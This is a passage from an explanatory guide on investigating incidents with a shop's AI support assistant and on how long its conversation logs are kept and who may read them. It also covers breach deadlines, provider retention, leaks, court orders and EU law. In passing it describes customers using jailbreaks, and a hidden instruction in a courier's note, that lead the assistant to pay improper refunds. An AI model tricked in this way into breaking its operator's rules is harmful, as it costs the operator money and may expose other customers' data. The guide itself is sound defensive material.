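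The two state laws apply to companies such as the shop's provider, not to businesses that only rent a model. They also concern severe events, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and six improper refunds are far less serious than that.

The GDPR could apply to the shop if it serves customers in the EU. Showing a customer other people's names and addresses is probably a personal data breach, but improper refunds alone are not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so operators should check which version is in force.

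Suppose the shop blocks the customer at 9:20 on a Monday and an employee works on the case eight hours a day. With a shared code, the employee knows by 10:50 which records the assistant retrieved for this customer. With separate logs, the employee doesn't know this until Tuesday afternoon and finishes checking other customers at 13:20 on Thursday, four hours after the first 72 hours have passed.

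The legal deadline may be counted from later than Monday morning, because it runs from when the shop becomes aware of a breach, not from when it blocks an account. An operator shouldn't rely on that, since regulators expect it to investigate promptly. The employee should look for disclosed records before working out which refunds were improper, even though the refunds drew attention to the customer.

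The report needn't be complete, because the GDPR lets an organisation supply information in phases. Hugging Face's public statements show how an account can develop. The company published its first notice three days after the attack ended. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how this notice reported access to some internal datasets and credentials while the company was still assessing the effects on customers. The detailed timeline followed on 27 July, two weeks after the attack.

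An early report has to state exactly what has been checked. Dubach points out that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't mean nothing left the system. The shop could likewise write that it found no other customers' orders in the four sessions it had read by Monday noon. The employee hadn't checked enough to write "No customer data was disclosed."

### Timing a drill

The shop can replace the illustrative durations with its own by running a drill. A manager uses a test account to have several conversations with both assistants, one of which includes a planted improper refund, and writes down what happened. An employee who hasn't seen those notes receives only the account holder's name and reconstructs the events. The manager records when each step of the reconstruction ends and compares the result with the notes.

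Speed alone is a poor measure of performance in a drill, because an employee could finish quickly by overlooking a session. The manager should also count the planted events the employee missed and the findings that no record supports. One drill could involve a visitor without a login, and another could involve a courier's note with a hidden instruction, so that the customer isn't always to blame.

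A few drills give only a rough idea of the worst case. If *n* drills and the next real incident are equally difficult on average and don't affect one another, the chance that the incident takes longer than every drill is

1/(*n* + 1).

After four drills, that chance is 20 percent. Reducing it to 5 percent takes 19 drills. Real incidents may also be harder than drills, because they can happen at night and nobody knows in advance that there is something to find.

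Timing each step separately is useful even in a single drill. If the employee waits three hours for permission to open the conversations and needs ten minutes to find them, a second person who can give permission will save more time than better search software.

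## How long should conversations be kept, and who may read them?

Investigators can't reconstruct a conversation that the shop has deleted, so they want every word the assistant received and wrote to be kept for as long as possible. But a stored conversation can leak, end up in court, pass to a buyer if the company is sold, or be read by a curious employee. A customer who asks about a late parcel may mention that they were away for chemotherapy, which the shop never needed to know.

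### What the retention period does to an investigation

The *retention period* is how long an operator keeps log records before deleting them. Suppose the shop's period is 30 days, and on day 45 a customer complains about a session on day 1. The software deleted the records of that session on day 31, so the employee can't tell whether the assistant broke a rule, or even whether the session took place.

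When misuse lasts for weeks, a short retention period can leave a misleading record. If a customer searched for a jailbreak from day 10 to day 14 and then used it until day 40, an employee who starts investigating on day 45 finds only the sessions from day 16 onward. Those sessions show the refunds but not the earlier refusals, so the customer appears to have arrived with a working jailbreak.

How long the shop needs to keep records depends on how late complaints arrive. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of *m* days, and the retention period is *R* days, the share of complaints that arrive while the record still exists is

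1 − *e*^(−*R*/*m*).

The next table also shows how many turns a leak could expose at any moment, for a shop that handles a million a month.

| Retention period | Records found, if complaints take 30 days on average | Records found, if they take 60 days | Turns in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 21% | 11% | 0.2 million |
| 30 days | 63% | 39% | 1 million |
| 90 days | 95% | 78% | 3 million |
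| 180 days | 99.8% | 95% | 6 million |
| 365 days | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 12 million |

Keeping conversations for 90 days instead of 30 preserves the evidence for about a third of complaints or more. Keeping them for a year instead of 180 days preserves it for at most one more complaint in 20 and doubles what a leak would expose. The shop can replace the assumed averages with its own by checking how long past complaints took to arrive. Complaint records will leave out misuse that no customer notices, which may take longer to come to light.

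### How long Microsoft and the model providers keep records

Microsoft keeps audit logs for Security Copilot, an assistant for companies' security staff, for 180 days by default and lets customers extend that. A complaint on day 45 would be well within the period. But, as with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the log leaves out the text of conversations. A separate tool stores that text only if an administrator has set up policies to capture it. The customer also has to turn on audit logging, so a company that relies on the 180-day default without checking may have no records.

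Model providers usually keep the text for a shorter time. Under their standard terms in 2025, OpenAI kept API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, and Anthropic deleted them within 30 days. As an exception, Anthropic could keep text for up to two years if its classifiers flagged the text as violating its usage policy, and it could keep the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. That exception would rarely help the shop, because the shop's refund rule isn't part of the provider's policy.

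Providers change these terms, and large customers can negotiate their own, so an operator should check its contract. Whatever the terms, it shouldn't rely on the provider's copy as a backup, because the provider keeps it for its own purposes and may not hand it over.

### Zero data retention

Some operators arrange for *zero data retention* (ZDR), under which the provider doesn't store the text of requests and replies after processing them. A law firm or a hospital might want this because its prompts contain other people's secrets. ZDR applies only to the provider's copy, and the operator can still keep its own.

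If the operator keeps no text either, an investigator has only codes, times, bills and the records of other systems. At the shop, these would prove that six refunds went out and which account received them, but not why the assistant paid.

A provider that can't reread a conversation has to judge it as it happens. Under its cybersecurity rules, OpenAI therefore applies additional checks to individual requests from ZDR customers. A suspicious request can return an error, sometimes partway through a streamed reply. The usual restrictions on users and organisations still apply above certain thresholds, so OpenAI presumably keeps some count of suspicious requests even though it doesn't keep their text.

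Checking a single request can reveal a series of refusals and reworded questions, because the request normally includes the earlier turns of its session. But the check can't compare that session with last week's or re-examine it later. If researchers discover a new jailbreak in March, a provider can search February's conversations for it only if it stored the text.

After an error or a block, the operator's own log may be the only readable record of the prompt that caused it. An operator with ZDR should therefore save the error code with the full request, at least until the appeal deadline has passed.

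An operator can also have ZDR for less of its traffic than it thinks. OpenAI's reviewed access programme for its cybersecurity models doesn't automatically include ZDR, and customers have to confirm it for each organisation and each *endpoint*, the address that receives a particular kind of request. The shop's chat assistant could have ZDR while its telephone assistant didn't.

A ZDR setting also does not prove that nobody kept the text. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Dragos sent AI services two million prompts containing *canary tokens*. A canary token is a fake password, key or web address that exists nowhere else, so anyone who uses it must have obtained the prompt or a copy. The test revealed break-ins at three providers and showed that some services had ignored ZDR settings.

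According to Cornelißen's German account of the study, *Dragos* (2026), none of the three providers knew about the break-ins until Dragos contacted them. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and the test ran until November. Some intermediaries had also read prompts or passed them to companies that should never have received them. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, responded by removing three providers and no longer listing 125 endpoints as eligible for zero data retention (ZDR).

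A canary can prove a leak, but a thief may never try the fake password, so some leaks may go undetected. It is still one of the few ways an operator can check a provider's promise. The shop could put a made-up customer's email address in its nightly test session, with a different address for each provider. Any message to one of those addresses would suggest that somebody had read the conversation, and the address would show which provider to question first.

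### Leaks

In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported finding 17.6 million files from 302.ai in a storage folder that anyone could open. 302.ai is an intermediary that gives customers access to models from many providers. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that more than 144,000 of the files were chat logs, with prompts, answers and timestamps. Some contained home addresses and dates of birth, which users had probably typed in themselves.

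Several of the logs came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer support chatbot. Its customers had probably never heard of 302.ai. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had copied the exposed files, and the folder went offline after they contacted the company.

A larger leak exposed conversations from Chat & Ask AI, an app built on other companies' models. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, an independent researcher gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) attributes this to a well-known mistake in setting up Firebase, Google's platform for app databases. The files contained users' entire chat histories. If the app had deleted chats after 30 days, the same mistake would have exposed only the latest month.

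An operator's own deletion schedule doesn't protect copies held elsewhere. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a security incident at Fireworks AI, which runs models for Notion and other operators, exposed some conversations with the AI assistant in Notion's note-taking program.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company planned to sell the platform together with the private conversations of more than 21 million US accounts. The sale would also include IP addresses, location data and the internal risk scores of users the company had flagged.

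The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. California's attorney general pointed out that Character.AI had promised users not to sell their data. The proposed agreement didn't require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections, and it set no limits on what the buyer could do with the data.

The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when Character.AI selected it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer, which turned out to be the investment firm Octave Advisors. The court also ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

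Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction with a bid of more than $32 million, up from $10 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai disputes that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will keep running the platform, and that chat histories will move with it so that users can still open them. The terms now exclude accounts of users under 18. The court has not yet approved the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

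The company's distinction is fair, since most users would probably rather keep their histories than lose them, but they still have no say in who will own their conversations. Any operator that scores its users could face the same problem with risk scores. If the shop went bankrupt, a customer's points could pass to a new owner along with the account, including points from false flags. Deleting expired points would keep them from being passed on.

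### Conversations in court

In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to examine what its models had written. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, but not API traffic under zero data retention (ZDR) agreements.

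OpenAI's obligation to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. The magistrate judge later ordered the company to remove identifying details from 20 million ChatGPT conversations and give them to the publishers, although the users who wrote those messages weren't parties to the case. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

An operator therefore can't promise users that a conversation will be gone after 30 days, only that it will be deleted unless the law requires otherwise. The operator also needs a way to stop the deletion of particular sessions, known as a *legal hold*. In the US, a company can face penalties if it lets its software delete relevant records after it has reason to expect a lawsuit. If the shop can't hold conversations individually, a dispute with one customer would force it to keep everybody's.

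### What European law requires

The EU's GDPR allows an organisation to keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. It sets no general number of days, and the organisation has to be able to justify the period it chooses. Replacing names with codes doesn't remove this limit, because the shop can still work out who C-20817 is. The shop could defend keeping conversations for 90 days if its records show that most complaints arrive by then, but it would struggle to defend ten years just in case they prove useful.

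Customers can ask for a copy of their data, which would normally include their conversations and points. They can also ask the shop to delete it, but the GDPR lets an organisation keep data it needs for legal claims, so a cheat can't use this right to destroy evidence.

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs, but only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically. Both the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the organisation that uses it must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A company that sells a high-risk product under its own name can be the provider even if it rents the model.

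These duties haven't started yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| AI feature | Does the six-month minimum apply? |
|---|---|
| The shop's support assistant | No |
| An office assistant that drafts letters | No |
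| A companion chatbot | Usually not |
| An agent that writes ordinary software | Usually not |
| An assistant that ranks job applicants | Yes, from December 2027 |
| An assistant that assesses whether people can have a loan | Yes, from December 2027 |
| AI that is a safety component of a medical device | Usually, from August 2028 |

Whether the minimum retention period applies can depend on how people use a feature. It doesn't apply to an office assistant used to draft letters, but a company that sets up the same assistant to rank job applicants may have created a high-risk system.

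The Act requires high-risk systems to log the events needed to identify risks and monitor how the system works. Much of that log can be metadata, and even these systems don't generally have to keep the full text of every conversation. An operator that kept the log for Microsoft's default of 180 days would fall slightly short of the required six months, which last between 181 and 184 days.

### Keeping less text without losing the evidence

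The shop can keep metadata and text for different periods. If it keeps codes, times, tool calls and filter verdicts for 180 days but conversations for only 30, the employee handling the complaint on day 45 can still establish that the session took place, which orders the assistant looked up and whether it paid a refund. These records may show that the customer saw somebody else's order, but not whether the customer tricked the assistant into showing it.

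Metadata needs protection too. A record showing that a named person contacted the sex doll manufacturer's support chatbot at two in the morning could embarrass them even if it included none of the conversation.

The shop could keep the text of selected sessions longer. The following comparison assumes 100,000 ten-turn sessions a month, a filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of turns, and 20,000 refunds, each in a different session.

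| Rule for conversation text | Turns in storage | Is the text of a day-1 refund session available on day 45? |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions for 30 days | 1 million | No |
| Flagged sessions for 180 days, others for 30 | 1.5 million | Only if the filter flagged it |
| Flagged and refund sessions for 180 days, others for 30 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| All sessions for 180 days | 6 million | Yes |

Keeping only flagged sessions tends to save the wrong ones, because a successful jailbreak may raise no flag, and the software would then delete the session after 30 days. Selecting sessions by what the assistant did avoids this problem. With the third rule, the shop stores about 40 percent as much text as it would if it kept everything for 180 days, and it still has the conversation behind every refund.

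The third rule fails when the harm is the text itself. If an assistant without tools gives dangerous instructions and the filter misses them, no action marks the session as worth keeping. The operator of such a feature has to either keep all conversations longer or accept that sometimes the record it needs will already be deleted.

Flagged sessions do need a longer period for another reason. The shop's points expire after 30 days, so a suspension can depend on a message from almost a month earlier. If the shop deletes that message on day 30, an employee who reviews the suspension a week later can't check whether the flag was justified.

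### What encryption adds

Encryption makes text unreadable without the right key, but how well it protects the text depends on who holds the key. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, automatically encrypts the files it stores and decrypts them for anyone who has permission to read them. 302.ai's files were in a public Azure folder, so everyone had that permission. To protect its conversations from the same mistake, the shop would have to encrypt them before storing them and keep the keys in another system.

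A separate key for each session also makes deletion more reliable. Old conversations tend to survive in backups, but once the shop destroys a session's key, nobody can read any copy of that conversation. For a legal hold, the shop keeps the keys for the affected sessions and destroys the others on schedule. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 100,000 sessions take about three megabytes.

This arrangement also works with the hash chain that protects the log against alteration. If the chain covers the encrypted text, its hashes still match after the shop destroys the key. Deleting the records themselves would leave gaps that a checker might mistake for tampering.

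Encryption doesn't help against a court order or a sale, because a court can require the shop to decrypt the conversations and a buyer would receive the keys.

### Who may open a conversation

Most employees who handle refunds need only the metadata. The shop could require one employee to request access to the text and another to approve it. The request would include the customer code, the dates and the reason, and access would end after a day. An employee who wanted to read a neighbour's complaints would then have to deceive or recruit a colleague.

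The second person can also delay an investigation, as in the drill where permission took three hours. Having several approvers reduces the delay. If three approvers are each unavailable a fifth of the time, and their absences are independent, all three are unavailable less than 1 percent of the time. But at night and on holidays they will often be away together, so the shop also needs an emergency procedure. The procedure could let one employee open a conversation alone, as long as a manager is notified immediately and somebody reviews the decision the next day.

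Requiring approval does little good if managers approve requests without reading them. In the search for unexplained "damaged" refunds, the employee had to read 40 conversations, and a manager who received 40 separate requests would soon stop reading them. The manager would pay more attention to a single request for the whole search, limited to the sessions on the program's list.

The shop should also record every time somebody opens a conversation, with the reader's name, the session and the reason, in a log that readers can't edit. The log has to cover access through exports and backups as well as the normal search tool. Otherwise an employee could read conversations without leaving a record, as Microsoft 365 administrators apparently could through Copilot's diagnostic logs.

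A model that analyses conversations also has access to them. If the shop sends conversations to a second provider for a summary, that provider may keep another copy under a different retention period. The shop can avoid this by running a model on its own computers, or it can at least include the second provider in its retention rules.

Somebody also has to check the access log. If a manager reviews a random tenth of all accesses, an employee who improperly opens 20 conversations has an 88 percent chance of having at least one reviewed, but an employee who improperly opens only one has a 10 percent chance. A program could instead check every access against the list of open cases. This would catch even a single improper access, unless the customer already had an open case.
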